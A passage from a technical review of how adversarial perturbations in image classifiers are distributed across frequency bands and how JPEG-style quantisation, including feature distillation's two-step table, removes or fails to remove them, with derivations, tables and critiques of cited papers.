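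Maiya and colleagues then measured damage directly by restricting the attack to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and low-frequency attacks worked best against an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training made the networks more robust across the spectrum but did not reverse the relative effectiveness of high- and low-frequency attacks.

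They trace the belief that perturbations are high-frequency noise partly to the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as defenses, mostly on CIFAR-10. They consider this weak evidence because the reverse test, deleting an image's low frequencies, also deletes much of what identifies the object. The resulting accuracy therefore can't show whether the perturbation was in those frequencies.

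Filtering the perturbation before adding it to the image can avoid this problem. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 perturbations remained harmful after either low-pass or high-pass filtering, while on Tiny ImageNet most of the harm came from low frequencies. Chen and colleagues had found the lowest-frequency part of perturbations nearly harmless to CNNs, so results may also depend on where a study sets the boundary between low and high frequencies.

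### A CNN whose first layer is a DCT

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several CNNs with the 8×8 DCT that JPEG uses, without quantisation, and trained the rest of each network. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, PGD with ε = 0.01 reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 14.4% accuracy and the DCT version to 31.4%. The DCT discards no information, so the gain cannot come from erasing the perturbation.

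To separate the effect of the DCT from that of the new architecture, they built a control network with trainable 8×8 filters instead of the fixed ones. They then tested both networks on images containing only the block averages or only the other 63 bands.

| First layer | Images | All bands | Block averages only | Other 63 bands only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | Clean | 80.8% | 54.6% | 25.8% |
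| DCT | Attacked | 47.2% | 39.9% | 20.3% |
| Trainable | Clean | 79.6% | 49.0% | 42.9% |
| Trainable | Attacked | 5.8% | 45.2% | 14.3% |

The figure of 47.2% is doubtful, since the same paper elsewhere gives about 31% for this network and budget. Liao and colleagues conclude that high frequencies do more of the harm, because both networks score lower on the attacked upper bands than on the attacked averages. The drop from clean to attacked accuracy is a better measure, and it supports their conclusion only for the control network, which loses 29 points on the upper bands and 4 on the averages. The DCT network loses 6 points on the upper bands and 15 on the averages. The harmful part of the perturbation seems to lie in whichever frequencies each network relies on. The label "high" is also loose, since it covers every frequency except the block average.

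In a further test, the gain in robustness came more from the lowest-frequency DCT filters than from the highest. Giving the control network just the three filters that compute block averages, one per colour channel, raised its accuracy under attack from 5.8% to 26.4%. Giving it the quarter of the DCT filters with the highest frequencies raised accuracy only to 10.1%.

### How attack, dataset and training could reconcile the findings

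Maiya and colleagues note that taking the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, moves some low-frequency information into the high frequencies. An FGSM perturbation on ImageNet can therefore be spread almost evenly across the frequency bands, as Liu and colleagues found, even though the network is most sensitive at low to middle frequencies. Much of the high-frequency part is then a by-product of the sign step, and removing it does little to restore the correct label. Perturbations from attacks without a sign step, such as the Carlini–Wagner attack CW2, should be more concentrated at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive.

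The dataset matters because it shapes those sensitivities, which is a further reason not to carry a table tuned on CIFAR-10 over to ImageNet.

Training can also change which frequencies are harmful, as adversarial training did on CIFAR-10. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that when a network relies more on low frequencies, perturbations against it are also more concentrated at low frequencies. This is a risk for a defender who retrains the classifier on compressed images. If the network learns to do without the detail that compression removes, the most effective perturbations may lie in the frequency bands that the quantisation table preserves.

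### Perturbations placed at low frequencies on purpose

Most of these measurements used attacks designed without regard to frequency. An attacker who expects a low-pass filter can confine the perturbation to the low frequencies that the filter passes.

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted adversarial perturbations to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of frequencies available each time. They used the momentum attack MIM on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. In one of their main settings, the attack could use 18% of all frequencies, and the low-frequency version corresponded roughly to the JPEG bands with $u$ and $v$ up to 3.

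Sharma and colleagues attacked the four best defenses from a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. These defenses process the image before it reaches the classifier, by denoising, random resizing, random geometric changes or median smoothing. The researchers put each defense's processing step in front of the same adversarially trained network. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, even when the attacker ignored the processing step. They succeeded as often against the network with the winning denoiser as against the network without it. Perturbations confined to the other sets of frequencies generally did worse, so the advantage did not come simply from searching fewer frequencies.

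Low-frequency perturbations did no better than unrestricted ones against undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, confining the attack to the lowest 4×4 of the 32×32 frequencies cut its success rate against an adversarially trained network from 54.6% to 26.5%. The perturbations were visible at this large budget, though people could still recognise the objects. Maiya and colleagues, who used a budget of 4/255 in their ImageNet experiments, describe low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets as imperceptible.

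Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) tested JPEG, which was not among those four defenses, in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. They first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an undefended ResNet-50, confining it to smaller and smaller sets of low frequencies. The pixel changes below are calculated from their mean squared errors.

| Share of frequencies available | Attack success | Typical pixel change, in levels out of 255 |
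|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1.6% | 100% | 2.1 |
| 0.4% | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 56.0% | 3.2 |

When the perturbation is limited to 1.6% of the frequencies, none of its patterns varies faster than JPEG's patterns with $u = 1$ or $v = 1$. Most of the perturbation therefore falls in the top-left corner of the quantisation table, where the standard steps are small. The attack still succeeded every time, but its pixel changes were about 60% larger.

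Guo and colleagues then placed standard JPEG at QF 75 in front of the classifier and ran a query attack in which the attacker learns only whether the label is still correct. The unrestricted version made no progress in 30,000 queries, probably because rounding erased most of its small random changes. The low-frequency version reduced the average squared error to about 0.001, or a typical change of 8 levels, without using knowledge of the compression. On the undefended network, it reached that error after a median of 1,128 queries. JPEG therefore greatly increased the number of queries the attack needed, but its protection depended heavily on the attacker not restricting the search to low frequencies.

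### What JPEG removes from cloaks and data poisons

Image cloaks and data poisons reverse the usual roles of attacker and defender. The owner of a picture adds the perturbation so that a generative model trained on the picture will learn its subject badly, and the person training the model uses JPEG to remove it. Because the target is not a classifier, the results don't directly measure accuracy under attack, but they do indicate how well an optimised perturbation survives compression.

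In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested six data poisons against textual inversion, a method that teaches an image generator a new object from a few pictures. They scored how closely the generated pictures resembled clean pictures of the object.

| Training pictures | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 |
| Poisoned, average of six poisons | 0.21 |
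| Poisoned, then JPEG at QF 25 | 0.37 |
| Poisoned, then JPEG and two changes to the training | 0.46 |

JPEG alone restored nearly two thirds of the lost similarity, but it did not restore the clean pictures themselves. Styborski and colleagues examined one poison closely and found that its pixel changes clustered around two values before compression and formed a single bell-shaped distribution afterwards. They interpret this as random compression error replacing the optimised signal. They attribute JPEG's success partly to the poisons' tendency towards high frequencies. However, QF 25 doubles every step in the standard table, including those for low frequencies, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of cutting high frequencies.

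JPEG compression removes much less of a perturbation that is designed to survive it. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents a cloak for face pictures that social-media sites will compress. The perturbation's energy lay mainly at low and middle frequencies. Its score for keeping its direction and size through JPEG was 91.3%, compared with a baseline of about 35%. Taking the square root of the combined measure inflates these scores somewhat; without the root, they would be about 83% and 12%.

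This evidence is preliminary because Fardin and colleagues used only four pictures and did not test whether a model trained on them would still produce convincing faces. Their figures for individual bands are also inconsistent. They give survival in the low bands as at least 95% in one place and 80–90% in another. Still, the result agrees with those of the low-frequency attacks on classifiers, which were tested on far more images.

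### Consequences for the quantisation table

The choice between a low-pass and a nearly flat quantisation table depends on which frequency bands contain the harmful part of the perturbation. A low-pass table, like the standard JPEG table, has small steps in the low bands and large ones in the high bands, while a nearly flat table has similar steps in all bands.

| Location of the harmful part | Low-pass table | Nearly flat table |
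|---|---|---|
| High bands, as for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the work of Maiya and colleagues | Targets the right bands and preserves coarse content | Can also work, but coarsens the low bands unnecessarily |
| All bands, if the damage follows the even spread that Liu and colleagues measured | Leaves the low-frequency part | Acts on the whole perturbation |
| Low to middle bands, as on ImageNet | Misses much of it | Acts on the right bands, but also on important image content |
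| Low bands by the attacker's choice | Leaves the attacker an easy route | Closes that route unless the perturbation is large compared with the step |

For ImageNet, the evidence against a low-pass table is stronger than the evidence for a flat one. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly deleted frequencies. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter of the bands hardly affected ImageNet accuracy, so large quantisation steps there may do little damage to accuracy, but they also remove little of the adversarial harm. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter reduced accuracy by about 35 points. A flat table therefore has to be coarse in the bands that ImageNet networks need most. Quantisation is gentler than deletion, since a large coefficient loses only some precision, but a defender cannot assume that this loss is harmless.

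Feature distillation is a compromise between these designs, since it uses its smaller quantisation step only for the frequencies where clean images vary most. In natural photographs these are mainly low frequencies, so an attacker who knows the quantisation table has a reason to concentrate the perturbation there. The smaller step therefore matters more than the larger one against such an attacker.

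## How large a quantisation step must be to remove a perturbation

Liu and colleagues propose that the quantisation step must be more than 16 times the perturbation budget ε. Their rule relies on a limit on how much an attacker can change a DCT coefficient and an assumption about the coefficient's value before the attack. The limit is sound, but the assumption fails for ordinary images unless the defender compressed them before the attack.

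### The 16ε rule

Let $S$ be a clean DCT coefficient and $D$ the amount that the perturbation adds to it. $D$ can reach 8ε in the coefficient for the block average. This coefficient is the sum of the 64 pixel values divided by 8, so raising every pixel by ε raises it by 64ε/8 = 8ε.

Liu and colleagues state the same limit for every frequency band but only sketch the reason. A fuller derivation, which is not in their paper, starts from the fact that each coefficient is a weighted sum of the 64 pixel values, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The attacker moves the coefficient furthest by raising every pixel with a positive weight and lowering every pixel with a negative one. The change is then ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so

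$$|D_{vu}| \le 8\varepsilon.$$

The four bands where $u$ and $v$ are each 0 or 4 reach this limit. In the others, the largest possible change is between 6.6ε and 8ε, so a separate rule for each band would gain little. The limit also holds after conversion to brightness and colour channels, because the absolute values of the weights in each conversion formula add up to 1.

Taken alone, the perturbation's coefficient rounds to zero if it is smaller than half a step, which is certain if

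$$Q > 2 \times 8\varepsilon = 16\varepsilon.$$

Liu and colleagues multiply the result by 256 because ε is on a scale from 0 to 1 and quantisation steps are in brightness levels. For budgets from 0.005 to 0.015, they obtain steps from 20.5 to 61.4, and they report that accuracy under attack levels off at about these step sizes. The other rows below extend their calculation, with 255 in place of 256 in the last two.

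| Budget ε | Pixel change, in levels | Largest coefficient change | Step must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 10.2 | 20.5 |
| 0.008 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| 0.015 | 3.8 | 30.7 | 61.4 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 128 | 256 |

At the common budget of 8/255, the step must exceed 128, but the largest entry in the standard luminance table at QF 50 is 121. To scale every luminance step in that table above 128, a defender would have to lower the QF to 3. At 16/255, the budget in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the step must exceed 255, the maximum in ordinary JPEG tables. The steps of 20 and 30 in the published version of feature distillation satisfy the rule only for budgets up to about 0.005 and 0.007, respectively.

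### Worst-case and typical perturbations

The rule protects against the worst case in each band, but an attacker cannot produce the worst case in many bands at once. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so the squared coefficients of the perturbation in one block add up to at most 64ε². A single coefficient of 8ε accounts for that whole sum. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the bands, as Liu and colleagues found for FGSM, its typical coefficient is no larger than ε, one eighth of the worst case.

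The 16ε rule leaves a wide margin for ordinary attacks. If the signs of an FGSM perturbation varied independently from pixel to pixel, only about 0.3% of its coefficients would exceed 3ε, and a step of 6ε would round nearly all of them to zero if the perturbation were quantised separately from the image. The levelling-off that Liu and colleagues report is therefore consistent with the rule but doesn't test it closely, since a much smaller step might remove almost as much.

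An attacker who knows the step can concentrate the perturbation in a few bands, but the bound on its sum of squares still limits how many coefficients can move by half a step. With a step of 8ε, half of what the rule requires, at most four of a block's 64 coefficients can move that far. Protection therefore weakens gradually as the step shrinks below the required size.

The rule is less informative for attacks that do not take ε as a setting. Liu and colleagues measured a largest pixel change of 0.027 for DeepFool on ImageNet, which would require a step of about 111, but this figure is misleadingly high because DeepFool changes most pixels far less. Their measurements correspond to a typical change of about half a level at MobileNet's usual input size of 224×224 pixels. CW0 alters few pixels but by large amounts, and they measured a largest change of 0.898. A single change of that size can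 move a coefficient by 55 units, so no practical quantisation step guarantees its removal.

### Why one pass can enlarge the change

In one-pass feature distillation, the defender applies the redesigned quantisation only when decompressing the image, after the attacker has altered it. To separate the effect on the perturbation from the effect on the picture, Liu and colleagues use the approximation

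$$\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{S + D}{Q}\right) \approx \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{S}{Q}\right) + \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{D}{Q}\right).$$

The two sides are equal when $S$ is a multiple of $Q$, but they can differ for other values. With a step of 30, a clean coefficient of 74 is reconstructed as 60. If the attacker adds 2, the coefficient becomes 76. Dividing by 30 gives 2.53, which rounds to 3, so the coefficient is reconstructed as 90. The approximation gives no change, because 2/30 rounds to zero, but the reconstructed coefficient changes by 30.

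Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, make the source of the error explicit. They write the clean coefficient as a multiple of the step plus a remainder $r$. In that notation, with $r$ allowed to be negative,

$$\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{S + D}{Q}\right) = \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{S}{Q}\right) + \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{r + D}{Q}\right).$$

Quantisation removes the perturbation only if $r + D$ stays within half a step of zero, where $r$ is the original coefficient's offset from the nearest multiple of the step and $D$ is the change the perturbation makes to that coefficient. Zhang and Gao adopt the 16ε rule, with a step of 16 for ε = 0.004, but this guarantees removal only when $r = 0$. In an ordinary image, $r$ can be anything up to half a step, and when it is near that limit, even a small change can move the coefficient to the next multiple. A larger step does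 not solve this, because the range of possible offsets grows with it.

The average effect can be calculated, although Liu and colleagues do not do so. Suppose that clean coefficients are spread evenly within a rounding interval of width $Q$, and that the attacker adds $D$, where $0 < D < Q$. A fraction $D/Q$ of the coefficients cross the upper boundary and come back one full step higher, while the rest come back unchanged. The mean change is therefore

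$$\frac{D}{Q} \times Q + \left(1 - \frac{D}{Q}\right) \times 0 = D.$$

Quantisation does not alter the mean change. In the example with $Q = 30$ and $D = 2$, one coefficient in 15 jumps by 30 and the other 14 do not move, so the mean change is still 2. The typical (root-mean-square) change, however, rises from 2 to about 7.7. If $D$ is at its limit of 8ε and the step is 16ε, half of the coefficients jump.

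Engineers sometimes create this situation deliberately by adding random noise, called dither, before rounding. *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) proves that if the noise is uniform over one step and the quantiser rounds down, the average output equals the original value. In the one-pass defense, variation in the picture's content can act as the dither.

If the even spread held in every band, one pass would leave the expected rise in the classifier's loss unchanged, at least in the linear approximation $\Delta L \approx \sum_k G_k D_k$. The defense could still help by adding random errors that spoil a barely successful perturbation. But coefficients are not evenly spread in every band. Liu and colleagues describe their distribution as roughly normal or Laplace (a sharper peak with longer tails), centred on zero. For a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ and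 a small $D$, a further calculation gives the surviving share of the mean change as

$$\frac{t}{\sinh t}, \qquad t = \frac{Q}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}.$$

| Standard deviation of clean coefficients | Mean change that survives a step of 30 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 30 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

One pass of quantisation therefore works well where clean coefficients are small compared with the step, because nearly all of them are far from a rounding boundary and become zero with or without the perturbation. In natural photographs, this is mostly true of the high bands. In the low bands, where coefficients vary widely, the perturbation survives almost completely on average. Most tables also have smaller steps there, so an attacker has two reasons to use low frequencies.

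### Why two passes can remove it

In two-pass mode, the defender also compresses the image with the redesigned table before the attacker alters it. This moves every coefficient to a multiple of its step, so the remainder is zero and the 16ε rule holds. With a step of 30, for example, the first pass changes a coefficient of 74 to 60. If the attacker then adds 12, the second pass divides 72 by 30, gets 2.4, rounds it to 2 and returns 60. Any change smaller than 15 disappears in the same way.

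If pixels could take any value, a quantisation step above 16ε in every band would make the second pass return exactly the image that the first pass produced. The classifier would receive the same image with or without the attack, so no perturbation within the budget could change its predictions or its accuracy, even if the attacker knew the quantisation table.

The guarantee holds only if the first compression pass happens before the attacker perturbs the image. A defender can arrange this if they control the camera or archive that first stores the picture and the attacker gains access only later. The guarantee does not cover a public service to which anyone can upload an image, because the attacker can upload one that has never been through the first pass. Compressing that upload twice does not help, because the first compression rounds the already perturbed values to multiples of the quantisation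 step and the second preserves those multiples.

Both passes must also use the same quantisation table and the same 8×8 grid. If the first pass used a step of 30 and the second a step of 40, a coefficient of 60 left by the first would be halfway between 40 and 80, and a tiny perturbation could decide which of the two it was rounded to. Cropping or resizing the picture between the passes also usually moves the coefficients off multiples of the step. The compression already applied to an ordinary JPEG file cannot replace the first pass, because it used a different table.

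### Pixel rounding and clipping

After the first pass, the decoder's rounding and clipping of pixel values can move coefficients away from multiples of the quantisation step before the attacker does anything. The same problem arises in steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures, because a message stored in quantised coefficients has to survive recompression by social networks. *Improving Dither Modulation based Robust Steganography by Overflow Suppression* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyses rounding and clipping separately.

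Rounding changes each pixel by at most half a level. Zeng and colleagues treat these errors as independent and uniformly distributed, with a variance of 1/12. The DCT preserves the variance, so the error in each coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.29. They calculate the chance that a coefficient still rounds to its original multiple of the quantisation step.

| Quantisation step | Chance that the coefficient survives rounding |
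|---|---|
| 1 | 91.60% |
| 2 | 99.95% |
| 3 or more | almost 100% |

Rounding alone is thus harmless at steps of 20 or more, but the attacker's change adds to the rounding error. A strict guarantee requires counting that error as an extra half level of budget, which increases the minimum step from 16ε to 16ε + 8, with ε now measured in brightness levels. For a budget of two levels, the step rises from 32 to 40. In practice, adding about 3 instead of 8 would nearly always be enough, because rounding errors rarely line up with the worst possible perturbation.

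Clipping is a bigger problem than rounding. Quantisation can increase a coefficient, which may push the pixels in a very bright or very dark block outside the permitted range. Zeng and colleagues measured this overshoot on greyscale images from BOSSbase and found that it grew as the quality factor fell. In a sample block at quality factor 65, clipping changed the coefficients far more than rounding did. Larger steps therefore protect against the attacker but also increase the disturbance from clipping.

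For example, this can make the 16ε rule fail for a plain block of brightness 252 with a step of 130, even though that step satisfies the rule for a budget of 8/255.

1. After subtracting 128, the block has an average coefficient of 8 × 124 = 992. The first pass rounds it to 8 × 130 = 1,040, equivalent to a brightness of 258.
2. The decoder clips the brightness to 255, which lowers the coefficient to 1,016.
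3. The attacker darkens every pixel by 6 levels, leaving a coefficient of 968.
4. The second pass divides 968 by 130, gets 7.45, rounds it to 7 and returns 910, or a brightness of about 242.

Without the attack, the second pass would have returned a brightness of 255. The attacker has used less than the full budget, and the final change is 13 levels instead of 6. In colour photographs, clipping can happen separately in the red, green and blue channels, so it can disturb the coefficients more often.

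Zeng and colleagues reduce the overshoot by scaling down the contrast of affected blocks and rounding their coefficients towards zero. Their proof that this removes all overshoot is unconvincing, because shrinking a coefficient that darkens a pixel makes that pixel brighter. They also explain that repeated compression makes coefficients more stable by reducing the overshoot. A defender could therefore compress the clean image several times before releasing it, preferably until another pass no longer changes it.

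### The cost to clean images

Quantisation removes faint texture as well as perturbations. If a fabric pattern contributes a coefficient of 12, a step of 30 rounds it to zero, just as it would round a perturbation of the same size. For patterns that vary both horizontally and vertically, the coefficient is four times the wave's amplitude. A step of 30 therefore erases such patterns when their amplitude is below 3.75 brightness levels. A step of 128 erases those with amplitudes below 16 levels and limits a block's average brightness to 17 possible values.

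Liu and colleagues tested MobileNet on ImageNet against FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and the three versions of Carlini–Wagner. They gave all 64 frequency bands the same step and increased it from 1 to 100. At first, larger steps raised accuracy on attacked images and lowered it on clean ones. The two accuracies crossed at steps between 30 and 40, and then both fell. At a step of 40, accuracy on clean images had dropped by 7.5%, which they considered unacceptable.

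The crossover marks a useful range of steps, but it is not necessarily the best step. Liu and colleagues attacked only images that the undefended network had classified correctly. On those images, clean accuracy would start at 100%, and the curves would cross at a larger step or not at all. The best step also depends on how often attacks occur. If they are rare, a defender should accept lower accuracy on attacked images to avoid mistakes on the many clean ones.

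They also found that attacked accuracy reached a similar level for all the attacks once the step was large enough, which they attributed to a step of about 40 removing the perturbation completely. That can hardly be right for CW0, whose largest pixel changes can move a coefficient by much more than half that step. A more plausible explanation is that quantisation removes only part of the perturbation and adds errors of its own. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports the same rise and fall when the standard table is scaled. It attributes the initial gain to coarse quantisation of high frequencies, and the later loss to the stronger compression needed to remove perturbations at lower frequencies.

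Moderate quantisation steps already cause much of the damage to the image. Liu and colleagues compressed three images with the feature distillation table, then doubled and tripled its steps. The error ratios below are calculated from their image-quality scores.

| Image | Squared error with doubled steps | Squared error with tripled steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times the original error | 2.9 times |
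| 2 | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

If all coefficients were spread evenly within their rounding intervals, the error would grow with the square of the step, so doubling and tripling the step would multiply the error by 4 and 9. The slower growth suggests that many coefficients were already rounded to zero at the original steps, since a larger step adds no further error to those coefficients.

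The accuracy lost to quantisation also depends on which colour channels the defender quantises. Zhang and Gao tested the same uniform steps on the red, green and blue channels and on JPEG's usual brightness and colour channels, using ResNet-50 and FGSM with ε = 0.008. For steps above about 20, quantising red, green and blue kept clean accuracy higher and made accuracy under attack up to nearly twice as high. They found much smaller standard deviations in the two JPEG colour channels, which they attribute to those channels' reduced resolution. Colour also varies less than brightness in most photographs, so a step that preserves the main brightness pattern can erase much of the colour.

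## How feature distillation assigns unequal steps to frequency bands

MobileNet's clean accuracy dropped by 7.5% with a step of 40 in all 64 frequency bands. Liu and colleagues tried to recover this loss by using a smaller step for the few bands they expected to matter most to the network. In the published table, 15 bands have a step of 20 and form the accuracy-sensitive band. The other 49 have a step of 30 and form the malicious-defense band.

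### The ranking procedure

The defender chooses the 15 bands from the statistics of clean images, without consulting the network:

1. Cut the images into 8×8 blocks and compute the DCT of each block, without quantising the coefficients.
2. Collect the coefficients for each frequency band from all the blocks. A 256×256 colour image has 32×32 blocks in each of its three channels, so it supplies 3,072 coefficients per band.
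3. Compute the standard deviation σ of the coefficients in each band.
4. Sort the 64 bands by σ.
5. Assign the steps:

$$Q_{vu} = \begin{cases} 20 & \text{if } \sigma_{vu} \text{ is among the 15 largest} \\ 30 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A coefficient of 74 comes back as 80 with a step of 20 and as 60 with a step of 30, so the smaller step reduces the error from 14 to 6. A coefficient of 12 comes back as 20 with the smaller step but as 0 with the larger one.

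Liu and colleagues describe this analysis for "each input testing image", which doesn't make clear whether every image gets its own ranking. A defender who uses two passes should fix the ranking in advance. Otherwise, a small perturbation could move a band from 15th to 16th place between the passes and raise its step from 20 to 30. The second pass would then round a coefficient that the first pass had set to 20 up to 30, even if the attacker had barely changed it.

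### How they chose 15 bands and two step sizes

To choose the number of finely quantised bands, Liu and colleagues gave the smaller step to the *n* bands with the largest standard deviations and measured clean accuracy for *n* = 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30. They wanted as few of these bands as possible, since each one lets more of the perturbation through, and judged that 15 was enough to preserve clean accuracy.

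The choice of *n* = 15 is approximate. The feature distillation paper tested no values between 10 and 15 or between 15 and 20, and it tuned *n* on test images, which can make the reported clean accuracy slightly too high. If the tests used the paper's usual 1,000 images, the standard error of each accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points. Comparing settings on the same images reduces this uncertainty, but small differences between neighbouring values of *n* could still be due to chance.

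The two step sizes changed more than the number of bands between an early version of the paper and the published one. The early version used a step of 1 for 15 bands and a step of 40 for the other 49. A step of 1 preserves nearly all the clean detail in those 15 bands, but also nearly all the perturbation. If the perturbation is spread evenly, as Liu and colleagues found for FGSM, 15 of the 64 bands contain 23% of its energy. Liu and colleagues had criticised standard JPEG for quantising low frequencies too finely to remove such a perturbation, but a step of 1 is much finer than any entry in the standard table at QF 50. The published step of 20 largely removes this inconsistency.

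### The argument from the network's sensitivity

Liu and colleagues justify the ranking with a derivative. The inverse DCT rebuilds the value of pixel $k$ as a sum of wave patterns,

$$x_k = \sum_{v,u} S_{vu}\, b_{vu}(k),$$

where $b_{vu}(k)$ is the height of the pattern at that pixel and $S_{vu}$ is its coefficient. They differentiate the network's output $F$ with respect to the pattern and obtain, in this notation,

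$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_{vu}(k)} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k} \times S_{vu}.$$

The result contains the coefficient, so they conclude that patterns with large coefficients contribute more to the output and need smaller steps.

But quantisation never changes the wave patterns, which are the same fixed cosines for every image. It changes the coefficients, so the relevant derivative is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial S_{vu}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\, b_{vu}(k).$$

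The coefficient does not appear on the right-hand side, so to first order the effect of a rounding error is this derivative multiplied by the error, however large the coefficient was. For example, a step of 30 rounds a coefficient of 200 to 210 and a coefficient of 20 to 30, an error of 10 in each case. If the network is equally sensitive to the two patterns, both errors change its output by the same amount.

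The sensitivity can still depend on the image, and networks may learn to rely on patterns that are strong in their training data. Liu and colleagues assume something like this when they write that a well-trained network should respond to each frequency according to its coefficients. Their formula does not establish this, and it would have to be tested on trained networks.

The formula multiplies the coefficient by its derivative, so it measures something slightly different: the first-order effect of strengthening or weakening a pattern by a given percentage. The coefficient's size matters when quantisation rounds it to zero, because that removes the whole pattern. Only coefficients smaller than half a step are rounded to zero, so this is a limited but useful basis for the ranking.

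### A better reason to rank by standard deviation

If a frequency band's coefficients are small compared with the quantisation step, they round to zero, and each error is only as large as the coefficient itself. A coefficient of 3 gives an error of 3 whether the step is 20 or 30. A smaller step therefore has little effect on the error in such a band, but it substantially reduces the error in a band whose coefficients are much larger than the step.

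This saving can be calculated, although Liu and colleagues do not do so. If the clean coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, the mean squared error from quantisation is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{t}{\sinh t}\right), \qquad t = \frac{Q}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}.$$

The fraction $t/\sinh t$ is also the share of a small perturbation's mean change that remains after one pass of quantisation. Quantisation therefore removes equal shares of a band's own energy and of the perturbation's mean change.

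| σ of clean coefficients | Squared error, step 30 | Squared error, step 20 | Perturbation surviving, step 30 | Perturbation surviving, step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 22 | 17 | 12% | 34% |
| 10 | 48 | 27 | 52% | 73% |
| 30 | 71 | 32 | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 75 | 33 | 99% | almost 100% |

Reducing the quantisation step from 30 to 20 lowers the squared error by about 41 units in a band with σ = 100, but by less than one unit in a band with σ = 3. The smaller step gives almost as much protection in the band with σ = 100, because a step of 30 removes hardly any of the perturbation's mean change there. In a band with σ = 5, the same reduction lowers the error by about 5 units and nearly triples the share of the mean change that survives quantisation. The large steps therefore belong in the bands with small standard deviations, as Liu and colleagues proposed.

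The order of the strongest bands hardly matters, since the savings at σ = 30 and σ = 100 are nearly equal. The calculation also does not justify the number 15. A defender could instead give the smaller step to every band whose standard deviation exceeds a chosen value. Detailed images would then have more bands with the smaller step than smooth images would.

These figures apply to one pass. In two-pass mode, ignoring pixel rounding and clipping, a step of 20 removes any change smaller than 10 and a step of 30 removes any change smaller than 15. The smaller step therefore gives less protection in every band in this mode, including those with large standard deviations. An attacker who knows the table would concentrate on the 15 finely quantised bands. The early step of 1 would have made such an attack very easy, and the published step of 20 is a compromise that suits both modes better.

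Squared error is also only an approximate measure of harm to a classifier. The ranking treats equal errors in two bands as equally damaging, but Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary CNN was least sensitive to waves added at the very lowest frequencies, where natural images vary most. A better criterion would combine the saved error with the network's measured sensitivity to each band. *JPEG Compliant Compression for Both Human and Machine, A Report* (2025) partly does this by estimating sensitivity from the change in a substitute loss. Ranking by standard deviation takes less computation because it needs only images, but it gives the same ranking for every network.

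### Which bands receive the smaller step

Liu and colleagues do not list their 15 bands. A diagram in the paper shows the sorted values in an 8×8 grid without naming the frequencies, and the supplement compares only the visual quality of compressed images. Most of the bands are probably at low frequencies, where natural images vary most and the largest standard deviations should mostly fall.

The 15 lowest bands on JPEG's zig-zag path are those with $u + v \le 4$, which form a triangle in the top-left corner of the table. If a band's standard deviation depended only on its straight-line distance from that corner, and fell as the distance grew, 13 of these bands would be among the 15 with the largest standard deviations. Bands (3, 2) and (2, 3) would replace (4, 0) and (0, 4). Real photographs can differ from this model, for example because buildings contain many horizontal and vertical edges,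 but a high-frequency band is unlikely to rank near the top in an ordinary collection of photographs.

An unofficial implementation of Liu and colleagues' method, published on GitHub by the user sibosutd, uses exactly this triangle. It follows the early version of the paper, with steps close to 1 inside the triangle and 41 elsewhere. The programmer listed sorting by standard deviation as unfinished, so the code is one reader's interpretation of the design and does not confirm the ranking. The triangle is still a reasonable basis for comparing feature distillation with standard JPEG.

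### Comparison with standard JPEG

Each cell below gives three luminance steps in this order: feature distillation with the triangular accuracy-sensitive band, standard JPEG at QF 50, and standard JPEG at QF 90. Liu and colleagues used QF 90 as a baseline because it kept the loss of clean accuracy below 1%.

| | u=0 | u=1 | u=2 | u=3 | u=4 | u=5 | u=6 | u=7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
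| **v=0** | 20 / 16 / 3 | 20 / 11 / 2 | 20 / 10 / 2 | 20 / 16 / 3 | 20 / 24 / 5 | 30 / 40 / 8 | 30 / 51 / 10 | 30 / 61 / 12 |
| **v=1** | 20 / 12 / 2 | 20 / 12 / 2 | 20 / 14 / 3 | 20 / 19 / 4 | 30 / 26 / 5 | 30 / 58 / 12 | 30 / 60 / 12 | 30 / 55 / 11 |
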